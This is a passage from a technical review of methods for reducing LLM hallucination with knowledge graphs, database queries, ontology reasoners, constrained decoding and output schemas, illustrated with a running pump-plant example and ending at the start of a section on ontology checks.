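Graphs may be better suited to questions that no single passage answers, such as what other researchers think of a particular method. *Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) describes a graph built for such questions from 127 papers on analysing 3D scans. An ordinary citation graph records only that one paper cites another. This one has 8,260 links that also record what the citing paper claims about the cited paper, and whether it criticises that paper, adopts its method, uses it as a benchmark or just mentions it.

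They first used these claims to answer 15 questions about the field. A program used relevant claims as extra search queries, and the model still received passages of text. GPT-4o compared the answers with those from ordinary RAG over three runs. On factual correctness, the graph system won 10 comparisons, lost 5 and tied 30, which is not a significant difference. Adding the claims directly to the prompt had not helped either. The test was small but fair, because both systems searched the same passages and the judge came from a different model family than the models that wrote the answers and extracted the claims.

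The second task was to write reports on how other researchers had received ten of the papers. The graph system used the graph's claims about each paper, while the text system retrieved 15 passages. GPT-4o rated the graph system's reports as denser in information in 23 comparisons and the text system's in 3, with 4 ties. Ding and colleagues explain that a text search for a paper often returns what that paper says about itself, not what others say about it. The two systems had different inputs by design, so the result does not show how much of the advantage came from the graph and how much from better material. A text system that received every paragraph citing the paper might have done just as well.

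Ding and colleagues then compared their system's reports on six papers with GraphRAG's. GPT-4o rated GraphRAG's reports as drawing on more diverse sources in all six cases, and as denser in five, with the sixth tied. Each system won overall in three cases. GraphRAG cost about 20 times as much to run, mainly because a model summarises the whole collection in advance. The five criteria for the reports did not include factual accuracy, so neither comparison shows which system made fewer unsupported claims.

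### Wrong answers when the right fact is in the prompt

A model can answer incorrectly even when the search finds every fact it needs. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B 5,000 questions about films. Each question came with up to 20 triples in plain text, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", including the ones needed for the answer. The model answered roughly one in ten questions incorrectly.

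Li and colleagues looked for signs of the cause inside the network. A transformer has attention components, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, and feed-forward layers, which process the result and store much of what the model has memorised. The researchers calculated two measures for each answer:

- **Attention to the direct path.** They took the triples on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer, and subtracted the attention to everything else from the attention to those triples. If 86% of the attention goes to the path and 14% elsewhere, the measure is 0.72.
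- **Match with the evidence.** They measured how similar the model's internal state was, as it wrote the answer, to its own encoding of the relevant triples. A poor match suggests that the model is relying on memory instead of the prompt.

They then split the answers at the median of each measure. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each group, including for questions that need two links and questions about tables.

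| Attention | Match with evidence | Films, one link | Films, two links | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Close | 5% | 15% | 81% |
| Concentrated on path | Close | 10% | 36% | 84% |
| Concentrated on path | Poor | 11% | 54% | 86% |
| Broad | Poor | 22% | 18% | 88% |

Answers with broad attention and a close match were the most reliable in all three tests. Li and colleagues conclude that models go wrong when they take a shortcut along the direct path, or when they fail to absorb the evidence and fall back on memory. The second cause has more consistent support, because the group with the highest error rate in each test had a poor match. Concentrated attention was associated with many more errors on two-link questions, but with fewer errors on one-link questions when the match was poor.

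Both relationships are weak. On the one-link questions, the correlation with errors was 0.05 for attention and 0.15 for the match, so neither measure alone accounts for more than about 2% of the variation. On tables, the model was wrong more than four times out of five in every group, so something else must cause most of those errors. Li and colleagues also note that they only observed these patterns. To show that a poor match causes errors, they would have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changed. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

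A classifier that used both measures separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. The best of the six other methods tested reached 0.69 and 0.50. However, the attention measure, as defined, requires the correct answer, because the direct path ends at that answer. An assistant in use would not have it, so it would need a substitute, such as the path to the answer it was about to give.

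The main experiments also didn't test the same facts in ordinary prose. Li and colleagues suspect that flattening a graph into a list of triples removes cues that normal sentences provide. But in Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, models did about equally well with formal relations and with sentences, which suggests that the effect may be small. If so, writing out the row for P-101 as a sentence would do little to stop a model from answering 120 °C.

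## What is gained when a query or a reasoner supplies the answer?

A developer can avoid relying on the model to copy 90 °C correctly by having a database supply the figure. The model then only translates the question into a query. If the plant keeps its equipment table as a knowledge graph, a SPARQL query for the limit of P-101 might look like this:

```
SELECT ?limit WHERE {
  plant:P-101 plant:maxLiquidTemperature ?limit .
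}
```

The middle line is a triple with a gap, marked by the question mark. The database finds every triple that fits the pattern and returns whatever fills the gap, in this case 90. The model can no longer invent the figure. The database can return 120 only if the data is wrong or the model wrote the wrong query, and an engineer who reads SPARQL can inspect the query.

### From a question to a result

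Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL-LLM*, describe a system that the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics uses to query large biological databases. One of their examples is "What is the HGNC symbol for the P68871 protein?", which asks for the official short name of a human gene. The system answers it in five steps:

1. The model splits the question into "Find protein" and "HGNC symbol for protein", and lists the kinds of things involved, which are proteins and genes.
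2. A search program retrieves similar questions that already have a query, and the parts of the schema that describe proteins and genes.
3. The model writes a query with this material in its prompt.
4. A program compares the query with the schema. The first draft asked for the "label" of a record that has no label, so the program reports the error and suggests "comment", and the model corrects the query.
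5. The database runs the query and returns HBB, the gene for part of haemoglobin. The model puts this into a sentence.

The model can still misreport the result in the last step. The web interface in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* reduces this risk by showing the user the query and the table of results.

When Smeros and colleagues removed parts of their system, performance fell most without the example queries. The examples also have to be good. For an unfamiliar company database, the researchers had another model write the examples, and the more complicated ones seemed to make the results worse.

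They score each query by F1, which combines the precision and recall of its result, so both missing and extra items lower the score. In a 2026 competition, the system averaged between 0.72 and 0.85 on four sets of questions with GPT-5.2. The runner-up averaged between 0.49 and 0.64, but it used GPT-4.1-mini, so the stronger model may explain much of the lead. Smeros and colleagues used older models and report a score of only 0.41 on 126 queries from the protein database UniProt, which are often far more complex.

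### A valid query can answer a different question

The check in step 4 finds queries that don't fit the schema, but a query can fit the schema and still retrieve the wrong information. For example, in the answer key for the competition's 2025 edition, the reference query for when Apollo 11 landed on the moon used the property "launchDate". It runs without error and returns a real date from the graph, but that date is four days too early. SPARQL-LLM used "landingDate" and lost points for it. Smeros and colleagues found 11 faulty reference queries among 100 questions.

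Another question was which country has the highest population. The reference query did not require the answer to be a country and returned Mudikandam, an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. SPARQL-LLM's better query did include this requirement, but it still returned a wrong answer, the Commonwealth of Nations, because the graph wrongly lists it as a country.

*Automating SPARQL Query Translations between DBpedia and Wikidata* (2025) notes that a valid query typically returns nothing or something unintended if it does not match the way the graph organises its facts. For example, if the model queries for what tank T-3 pumps into, instead of what pumps into T-3, the database returns nothing. The assistant may then misread the empty result and tell the engineer that no pump feeds the tank.

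### The 2023 data.world benchmark

The best-known evidence for querying a graph is *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* by Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), who worked at data.world, a company whose data platform uses knowledge graphs. GPT-4 answered 43 questions about insurance data, such as the average time to settle a claim. In one condition, the prompt contained the definitions of 13 database tables, and the model wrote queries in SQL, the standard language for such databases. In the other, the prompt contained an ontology of the insurance business, and the model wrote queries in SPARQL, which a program translated into SQL for the same tables.

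GPT-4 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly with SQL and 54.2% through the graph. On questions that required more than four tables, it got none right with SQL and over a third right through the graph.

The graph version had extra context, however, because the researchers had already linked each term in the ontology to the right table and column. For example, the database has both an internal claim identifier and the claim number that staff use, and GPT-4's SQL returned the internal identifier. In the graph, a query for the claim number automatically leads to the correct column, although GPT-4 did not always write that query. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that one could call their result predictable for this reason. To separate the effect of the graph from that of the context, they would have had to put the same information in the SQL prompt.

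The errors also differed. GPT-4 invented column names, values and links between tables when it wrote SQL. When it wrote SPARQL, the researchers saw no invented classes or properties, but it sometimes followed the wrong path through the graph or reversed a relation. Less invention may not make mistakes easier to notice, because a database rejects a query for a column that does not exist, while a query that follows a wrong path can return a plausible result. In a follow-up, data.world (2024) used the ontology to find and repair faulty queries.

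### What newer models change

Newer models write much better SQL. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, ran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each to compare SQL written by the model with a semantic layer, a list of business measures and categories that people have defined in advance. With the layer, the model chooses from this list, for example "total loss" by "policy", and a program writes the SQL. Both researchers work for dbt Labs, which sells such a layer.

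| Method | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, original tables | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer, original tables | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| SQL, three combined tables added | Not tested | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, three combined tables added | Not tested | 98.2% | 100% |

With the original tables, the semantic layer got every answer right on eight questions and none on the other three. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, those three required links between tables that the layer could not express. Using the layer for those eight questions and SQL for the other three would have produced about 92% correct answers with Sonnet and 100% with Codex.

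Adding three tables that combined data from several others raised SQL accuracy by 20 to 25 points. Much of the advantage of a graph or a semantic layer may therefore come from working out in advance how the tables fit together. A program can do this, since a language model designed the three tables. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same questions with a product that builds its description of the data automatically. This is also a vendor's result, and it is easy to tune a product to 11 published questions.

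Ganz and Perigaud argue that a semantic layer fails safely because it returns an error message where SQL might return a plausible wrong number. This is true when the layer does not cover a question, but if the model chooses the wrong measure, the layer will calculate it and return a wrong number without an error message. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on the eight questions the layer covered, although the published scores do not separate wrong numbers from error messages.

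*Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* compared SPARQL with SQL more closely, using records of brain scans. A program generated the SQL tables from the ontology, so both versions had the same data, names and explanatory comments. The table shows each model's best result on 21 questions.

| Model | SPARQL | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 57% | 52% |
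| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed | 100% | 57% |

The researchers credit the ontology's structure for SPARQL's better results, because a query can follow any relation in either direction, while an SQL query has to link the tables from the correct side. But the two smallest models did better with SQL, so this structure helps only models that can use it. The comparison also favoured SPARQL because the researchers had refined the ontology and instructions using these same questions, and because each SPARQL figure is the best of 96 configurations, compared with eight for SQL. They expect that a hand-designed database would narrow the gap.

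*From SQL to Knowledge Graphs* (2026) also reports higher accuracy with graphs in one category of questions, at 80% against 69% for SQL. Its graph came from reorganising an untidy SQL database, so tidying the data may explain part of the difference.

Even strong models often answer incorrectly when a question depends on knowledge that is not in the schema. *EntSQL* (2026) tests this with questions that mostly require a company's private rules and definitions. The best system answered 15.9% correctly when given long company documents. In a separate comparison using short, relevant extracts, the best result was 21.4%. The same problem arises when an engineer asks for all "critical" pumps but the plant defines "critical" only in a manual. The model has to guess which property or threshold the word refers to, and the database will return a list even if the guess is wrong.

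### Adding a reasoner

These databases mostly return facts that someone has entered, or totals calculated from them. OA-RAG, the system that Yang and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions, also gives the model access to a reasoner, so its queries can return inferences as well. The model first tries to answer the question on its own. It can then make up to ten queries of three types, shown here with examples from the plant:

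| Query type | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DESCRIBE | The ontology's entry for one concept, including its definition and relations | DESCRIBE "centrifugal pump" |
| ASK | Whether a statement follows from the ontology's rules | ASK {"centrifugal pump" "is a" "pump"} |
| SELECT | The concepts or relations that meet given conditions | SELECT ?x WHERE {?x "has part" "EPDM seal"} |

If a statement does not follow from the rules, ASK returns "Not Entailed". The prompt defines this as unknown, not false, in line with the open-world assumption.

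Three further mechanisms help the model use the results:

- **Name linking.** A query works only if it uses names from the ontology. A program ignores differences in capitals and spacing, and recognises recorded synonyms. If a name still has no match, the program suggests the five closest ones. If it has several, the program lists them so that the model can choose.
- **Fallback search.** If a SELECT query finds nothing, an ordinary keyword search looks through the ontology's entries, including their definitions, and suggests concepts for the model to inspect.
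- **Clean answering step.** The program discards failed and empty queries. The model then answers from a fresh prompt that contains the question, the remaining evidence and its draft answer. If no evidence remains, it answers from memory.

One test question, based on the Gene Ontology, asks for biological processes that negatively regulate signalling and regulate a pathway involving a protein called STAT. A single SELECT query can contain both conditions. If a process negatively regulates one pathway, and the ontology classifies that pathway as signalling, the reasoner derives that the process negatively regulates signalling, so nobody needs to have recorded this separately. Three processes meet both conditions.

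### Where exact queries succeed and fail

Yang and colleagues asked 600 open questions like this one, 200 each about the Gene Ontology, FoodOn and SNOMED CT. An answer counts as correct if it names at least one concept and no wrong ones. As in the multiple-choice test, the researchers repeated nearly all the questions with the relevant facts in prose definitions. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. The simpler agent also searches the ontology repeatedly, but only as text.

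| Facts | Method | Gene Ontology | FoodOn | SNOMED CT | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal relations | No ontology | 4.5% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| | Simpler agent | 39.0% | 32.0% | 23.5% | 31.5% |
| | OA-RAG | 62.5% | 34.0% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Prose definitions | No ontology | 4.5% | 14.4% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| | Simpler agent | 42.0% | 30.9% | 25.4% | 32.9% |
| | OA-RAG | 22.0% | 21.1% | 26.5% | 23.2% |

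OA-RAG averaged 59.7% across open and multiple-choice questions in both versions, while the simpler agent, the next-best method, averaged 49.7%. With Llama-3-8B, the averages were 44.3% and 28.9%.

The rise from 8.3% to 62.0% is impressive, but a reasoner also produced the answer key, so the result of any query that translates the question correctly will be marked correct, whether or not the ontology is right about biology. The 62.0% mainly measures how often a small model finds the right names, writes a suitable query and reports the result. The gain also depends heavily on the ontology. On FoodOn, OA-RAG was only two points ahead of the simpler agent.

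When the facts were in prose, OA-RAG did worse overall than the simpler agent. Its main difficulty was finding the evidence. Across both models and both versions of the test, it retrieved all the necessary evidence for 61.7% of the multiple-choice questions, whose options suggest what to look for, but for only 23.6% of the open ones. When it found the evidence, it usually cited it. Without the fallback search, Qwen's score on the prose version fell from 23.2% to 17.8%.

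A low score here can reflect unanswered questions as well as false statements. On the prose version of the Gene Ontology questions, OA-RAG left 62.5% unanswered because Qwen's exact queries rarely found a correct concept. It answered the other 75, getting 44 right and 31 wrong. The simpler agent got 84 right, but the published figures do not show how many of its other 116 responses were wrong rather than empty. If most were wrong, an engineer might reasonably prefer OA-RAG.

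In Yang and colleagues' test, models trained on an ontology answered far fewer open questions than a program that queried one. Liu, Gan and colleagues (2025) produced the versions of Llama-3-8B trained on SNOMED CT in *OntoTune*, without using any answers written by people. The model wrote about each medical concept twice, once from memory and once with the concept's definition, synonyms and broader categories in the prompt. The researchers then took the concepts whose two texts differed most and trained the model to produce the better-informed text without the added information. The best of these trained models answered 11.2% of the open questions, compared with 7.8% for the original model and 45.0% for OA-RAG. This comparison is as unfair to training as the multiple-choice one, but a model would also have to memorise a great many relations to match a program that can look them up.

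### Labels for how well the evidence supports an answer

After answering, OA-RAG lists the evidence it relied on and assigns one of four grounding levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Entailed | The answer follows logically from the evidence |
| Supported | The evidence makes the answer reasonable, possibly with the model's own knowledge |
| Related | The evidence is relevant but does not settle the question |
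| Unrelated | The evidence has no bearing on the question |

The labels correlated with accuracy on 6,781 medical questions, most of them from exams. With Qwen, 94.9% of the answers labelled "entailed" were correct, compared with 82.1% of those labelled "supported" and 72.1% of the rest. A reader could use the labels to decide which answers to check first, though "entailed" and "supported" together covered only 39.7% of the questions.

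The model assigns these labels itself. No reasoner confirms that an "entailed" answer follows from the evidence, and about one in 20 such answers was wrong. The labels may also identify easy questions instead of good evidence. If an ontology has an entry that settles a question, the fact is probably well known, and the model might have answered correctly without consulting it. Comparing the accuracy of the model's initial answers for each label would show how much of the difference existed before any queries.

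Much of it may well have been. Qwen averaged 84.7% on the six medical tests when it only reasoned before answering, and 84.9% with the full OA-RAG. Some queries did help. In one case, a patient had liver damage after an operation, and the model first blamed a blood transfusion. It then looked up "Halothane hepatitis", found that the anaesthetic halothane causes it, and chose the right answer. Because the average barely rose, such corrections must have been rare or offset by queries that turned right answers into wrong ones.

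Both models are small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. A larger one would probably write better queries and judge its evidence more accurately, but it would also answer more questions correctly without queries. Queries are likely to help most on questions like the limit for pump P-101, where the fact exists only in the plant's records.

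## Can a schema or a fixed list stop invented names?

A query can supply the temperature limit for P-101, but the model still writes the rest of the answer and can cite a bulletin that does not exist. If the plant has a complete register of bulletins, developers can try to keep the model to it in three ways. They can put the register in the prompt and tell the model to use only those names. They can require a fixed output format, such as a form with a field for the bulletin number. Or they can use constrained decoding, in which a program blocks forbidden tokens while the model writes.

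A model can fail to follow an instruction, and a required format ensures only that the bulletin field is filled in. Constrained decoding guarantees that the name comes from the register, but it can still be the wrong name.

### How constrained decoding works

The program first arranges the permitted names in a prefix tree, or trie, where names that begin in the same way share a branch. It then repeats these steps for each token:

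1. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program finds the tokens that would continue at least one permitted name and sets the probability of all others to zero. In practice, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains, it sets the logarithm of each forbidden probability to minus infinity.
3. The program divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
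4. It picks a token at random according to the new probabilities and moves along the tree.

A token can cover several characters, so it may span more than one step of a tree built from single characters. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes a program that computes in advance which of a model's 32,000 to 262,000 tokens fit at each point. Developers can enforce an output format the same way, using a grammar instead of the list of names.

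Suppose the plant's register contains three bulletins, and an engineer asks which one explains how to replace a pump seal. The right answer is SB-12, but the model is most likely to write SB-77. For simplicity, each digit is one token. After "SB-", the model gives 7 a probability of 80% and 1 a probability of 15%. After "SB-7", it gives 90% to another 7, 6% to 4 and 2% to 0. After "SB-1", it gives 80% to 2.

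Both 7 and 1 can begin a permitted name, so the program keeps them and rescales their probabilities to 84% and 16%. If it picks 7, it must then block the second 7, which raises the probability of 4 from 6% to 75% and of 0 from 2% to 25%.

| Output | Subject | No constraint | Constraint on each token | Constraint on whole names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-77 | Does not exist | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| SB-74 | Testing relief valves | 5% | 63% | 26% |
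| SB-70 | Lubricating motor bearings | 2% | 21% | 9% |
| SB-12 | Replacing pump seals | 12% | 16% | 65% |

With a constraint on each token, the output is always in the register but has an 84% chance of being wrong. The error is also harder to notice, because an engineer who looked up SB-77 would find that it does not exist, but SB-74 is a real bulletin.

Much of the problem comes from choosing one token at a time, because the program can pick the first 7 before it has to block the second. The method in the last column avoids this by calculating the probability of each complete name and then renormalising the probabilities. That is easy with three names, but Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that the exact calculation is intractable for a format with countless valid outputs, so researchers use approximations. Neither method helps if the register has no bulletin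 on seals, because every permitted output is then wrong.

### The Online-CADCOM experiment

Online-CADCOM is a website that helps engineers choose design software from an inventory of 82 verified tools. Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, measured how often language models recommended tools outside this inventory. They wrote 12 prompts for each of four fields: circuit-board design, circuit-board calculators, power supplies and transformers. They sent each prompt three times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tested three measures:

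- **Database records.** The prompt includes details of relevant tools and the names of all 82.
- **Name list.** The prompt lists the 82 names several times, with the instruction "You MUST ONLY recommend tools from the following verified database".
- **JSON.** The model must reply in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, which here include "toolName" and "toolId".

None of these measures restricted the names during decoding. The researchers tested six combinations of them on one standard model from each company, then repeated the test on a newer generation. They also ran each company's reasoning models or modes with none of the measures and with all three, which brought the total to 6,912 calls. The table shows the average share of tool names in the standard models' replies that were not in the inventory.

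| Configuration | Records | Name list | JSON | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | No | No | No | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| C1 | Yes | No | No | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| C2 | No | Yes | No | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| C3 | No | No | Yes | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| C4 | Yes | Yes | No | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| C5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.8% | 7.5% |

All three measures together cut the rate from about 66% to about 7%. The name list alone produced 91% of that reduction in the first generation and 99% in the second. The database records also contained all 82 names, but without the instruction to use only those names, models used names outside the inventory about twice as often. The instruction therefore seems to matter more than the details about each tool, although repeating the list may also have helped.

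Adding JSON to the other two measures cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 22.6% to 11.3%, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reasoning before answering did not help. With all three measures, the reasoning models averaged 7.8% in both generations.

Models can keep to a list more reliably when they call software functions, as in Kitware's assistant with its fixed set of tools. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent ...*, found no calls to non-existent functions in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models. The rate for Qwen3 models reached 1.87% at 14 billion parameters and was zero at 32 billion. Yet 11% to 15% of the names that Claude models recommended on Online-CADCOM were outside the inventory, even with all three measures. The rate is probably higher there because a request for advice, unlike a function call, invites comparisons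 with well-known products.

### Why JSON alone raised the rate

JSON without a name list raised the rate by 10 percentage points in the first generation and 15 in the second. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 60% to 85%. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that required fields create slot-filling pressure, because the model has to put something in "toolName" and, without a list, uses a name from memory. Some entries, such as "Practical Tips", were not tools, which fits this explanation.

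However, part of the rise may come from the way names were detected. In JSON replies, the detector read names directly from the fields and missed almost none. In free text, it could recognise every tool in the inventory, but it found other tools only if they matched certain patterns or a short list of known products. In a validation sample of 50 replies, 27 of the 28 names it missed were in free text from models with none of the three measures. If the detector found 100 names in such replies, 66 of them outside the inventory, and missed another 15 that were also outside it, the true rate would be 81 out of 115, or 70%, rather than 66%. An error of this size would explain some of the 10-point rise but probably not the 25 points for GPT-5.2.

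If slot-filling is the cause, letting the model leave fields empty should reduce the effect. Menxhiqi and Marinova did not test this, but Usman (2026) tested a similar remedy on unanswerable questions in *PhantomFill*. One task asked how people had reacted to a social-media post, and gave the number of replies but not their text. The table shows how often five of the 13 models invented a reaction.

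| Model | Free text | Required fields | Fields with an "insufficient evidence" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence of slot-filling, because it was almost always honest in free text but never honest when fields were required. Opus usually refused to fill in the form. Most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) invented reactions in nearly every free-text answer, so the form had little room to make them worse. The option to report insufficient evidence did not help them much. In about 200 trials, Usman used constrained decoding that allowed this option, and five open-weight models never chose it for the three fields that described the reaction.

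The type of field also mattered. In a second task, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer's call that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because it had to choose from a fixed list of moods. But in the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. A fixed list with no entry for "unknown" or "none of these" can therefore cause a false claim.

Allowing empty fields would probably help Online-CADCOM less than it helped GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6, which both studies tested, did not use the option in 90% of Usman's trials. If a model picks LTspice, a real circuit simulator, as the best tool for a job, nothing would lead it to leave the field empty unless its input shows that LTspice is not in the inventory. The option might remove entries like "Practical Tips" but leave most of the real products that are missing from the inventory.

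A schema that sets a minimum number of entries creates similar pressure. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to extract items from 558 real documents. One email contained a single request, and the schema asked for at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, an ordinary sentence and "Thanks, Alan". In documents with fewer items than the minimum, the share of lists with too many entries was:

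- 34.5% with no minimum
- 55.4% with a minimum in the schema but no enforcement
- 90.1% with an enforced minimum
- 51.0% with an enforced minimum and permission to write "N/A"

The minimum did not lengthen the lists for documents that already had enough items, so the pressure to pad came from entries that the models could not fill truthfully. About half of the extra entries were real text from the document, so checking that each entry appears in the source would not catch them. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but they then missed 24% of the true items instead of 17%.

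### What the Online-CADCOM rates measure

The fall from 66% to 7% mostly shows that models follow a list when given one. Without the list, they had no information about which 82 tools were in the inventory. GPT-5.2 recommended Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro, all real products that a circuit-board designer might reasonably use, and the study counted all three as hallucinations. With all three measures in place, it recommended KiCad and two calculators from the inventory. The study did not assess which answer was more useful, or whether the identifier in the "toolId" field belonged to the named tool.

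Menxhiqi and Marinova classified the 197 most frequent names from outside the inventory, which made up about three quarters of all mentions of such names across all configurations. Of the classified mentions, 59% referred to real tools, 23% were near misses for tools in the inventory, and 18% were vague labels. None of the 197 names was invented, but an invented name is likely to appear only once or twice, so an audit of frequent names would probably miss it.

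The abstract's claim that most of the remaining mentions are real tools is less certain. With all three measures, about 7.4% of all names were still errors. Real tools from outside the inventory made up 2.9% of all names, or about two fifths of those errors. If every ambiguous name counted as a real tool, the 2.9% would rise to 5.3%, or about seven tenths of the errors.

These rates are also per name, while an engineer reads a whole answer. If a share r of names is outside the inventory and errors are independent, an answer with n names has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of containing at least one such name. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and averaged 14.2 names per answer, so the chance for one of its answers would be 1 − 0.967^14.2, or about 38%. The next table compares the results of this calculation with the rates the study reports, all for models with the three measures in place.

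| Model | Names per answer | Outside the inventory | Calculated share of answers affected | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.8 | 5.3% | 38% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 11.3% | 85% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.0 | 5.9% | 39% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 13.3% | 93% | 91.7% |

The calculated figure is too high for Sonnet 4.5 because the model's errors were concentrated in certain answers. Its error rate was 26% for circuit-board design tools and 2% for transformers.

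The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of answers that contained at least one name from outside the inventory. The abstract gives a range of 35% to 63%, while the body gives 91.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and, in another passage, a range of 25% to 96%. None of the tables reports this share, but the number of names and the error rate for Sonnet 4.6 fit the 91.7% figure well, so the abstract's upper limit is too low for at least one model. The body gives an average of 49.5%.

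### Do output formats make answers less accurate?

A format can also affect whether the content is correct. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, in free text and in four formats, including JSON. Average scores fell by several points for almost all the open-weight models. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models scored no lower on average when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when the researchers enforced formats other than JSON.

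*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to enforcement. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three open-weight models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies agree fairly well on Qwen3-8B, where Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found an extra loss of about 2 points. Their study did not test Llama-3.1-8B, so the disagreement may come largely from one model that handles enforced formats badly.

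Task difficulty and form length also matter. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to solve 100 hard mathematics problems and fill in a long JSON form with their reasoning and answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. With equally detailed instructions in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the longer prompt explains only a small part of its loss. Haiku often reached its token limit before finishing the form, which may be why Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained with four times the token limit.

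JSON made little difference on easy problems, but even a strong model can lose a little accuracy on problems near the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven fewer correct answers out of 133.

Fan, and separately Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, found that models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned in free text first and then filled in the form. An assistant that has to calculate a pressure drop should therefore finish the calculation before it writes the JSON.

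### Restricting a model to paths in a knowledge graph

Developers can also use constrained decoding to keep a model's reasoning within a knowledge graph. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this in four steps:

1. A program finds the things named in the question and collects all paths within a set number of links from them.
2. It writes each path as text, splits the text into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree.
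3. A small model writes several paths. The program multiplies each token's probability by 1 if the token continues a stored path and by 0 if it does not. After each path, the program lifts the constraint and the model proposes an answer.
4. A larger model reads the paths and proposed answers, and writes the final answer without any constraint.

*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) uses a similar method, but applies the constraint to one triple at a time and leaves the text between triples unconstrained.

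Luo and colleagues report "zero hallucination", meaning that every path the small model writes exists in the graph. The final answer can still be false. Suppose the plant's graph contains "P-101 – feeds – T-3" and "T-3 – feeds – boiler", and an engineer asks what feeds T-3. If the program only follows links forwards, the only path from T-3 leads to the boiler. The model may then wrongly answer "the boiler" and cite a real path as evidence.

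*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a test in which removing the constraint hardly changed the accuracy of the answers, but far fewer of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph. The constraint therefore mainly gave users evidence they could look up.

An incomplete graph causes further errors. *TRIAGE* (2026) warns that graph-constrained systems fail silently when the graph lacks a fact or contains a wrong one, because nothing in the output shows whether the graph or the model is at fault. A limit on path length can have the same effect. If the program collects paths of at most three links, the model cannot reach a right answer that is four links away.

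*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proves that no filter based only on an incomplete graph can keep every true path and block every false one. For example, P-101 might feed tank T-4 at one plant but not at a second, while the two plants have identical graphs that don't record whether it does. The filter has the same information about both plants, so it must either block a true path at the first or allow a false one at the second.

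## Can an ontology catch wrong answers after they are written?

A constraint can keep the nonexistent bulletin SB-77 out of an answer, but the model may still choose the wrong real bulletin. Developers can instead let the model answer freely, check the answer against an ontology, and have the model try again if the check flags it. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. False alarms matter because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one when it tries again.

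### From rules to tests on a query

Most of the checks in this section test the database query behind an answer. A query already consists of triples, so a program can compare it with the ontology's rules. For the plant, four kinds of rule become four tests:

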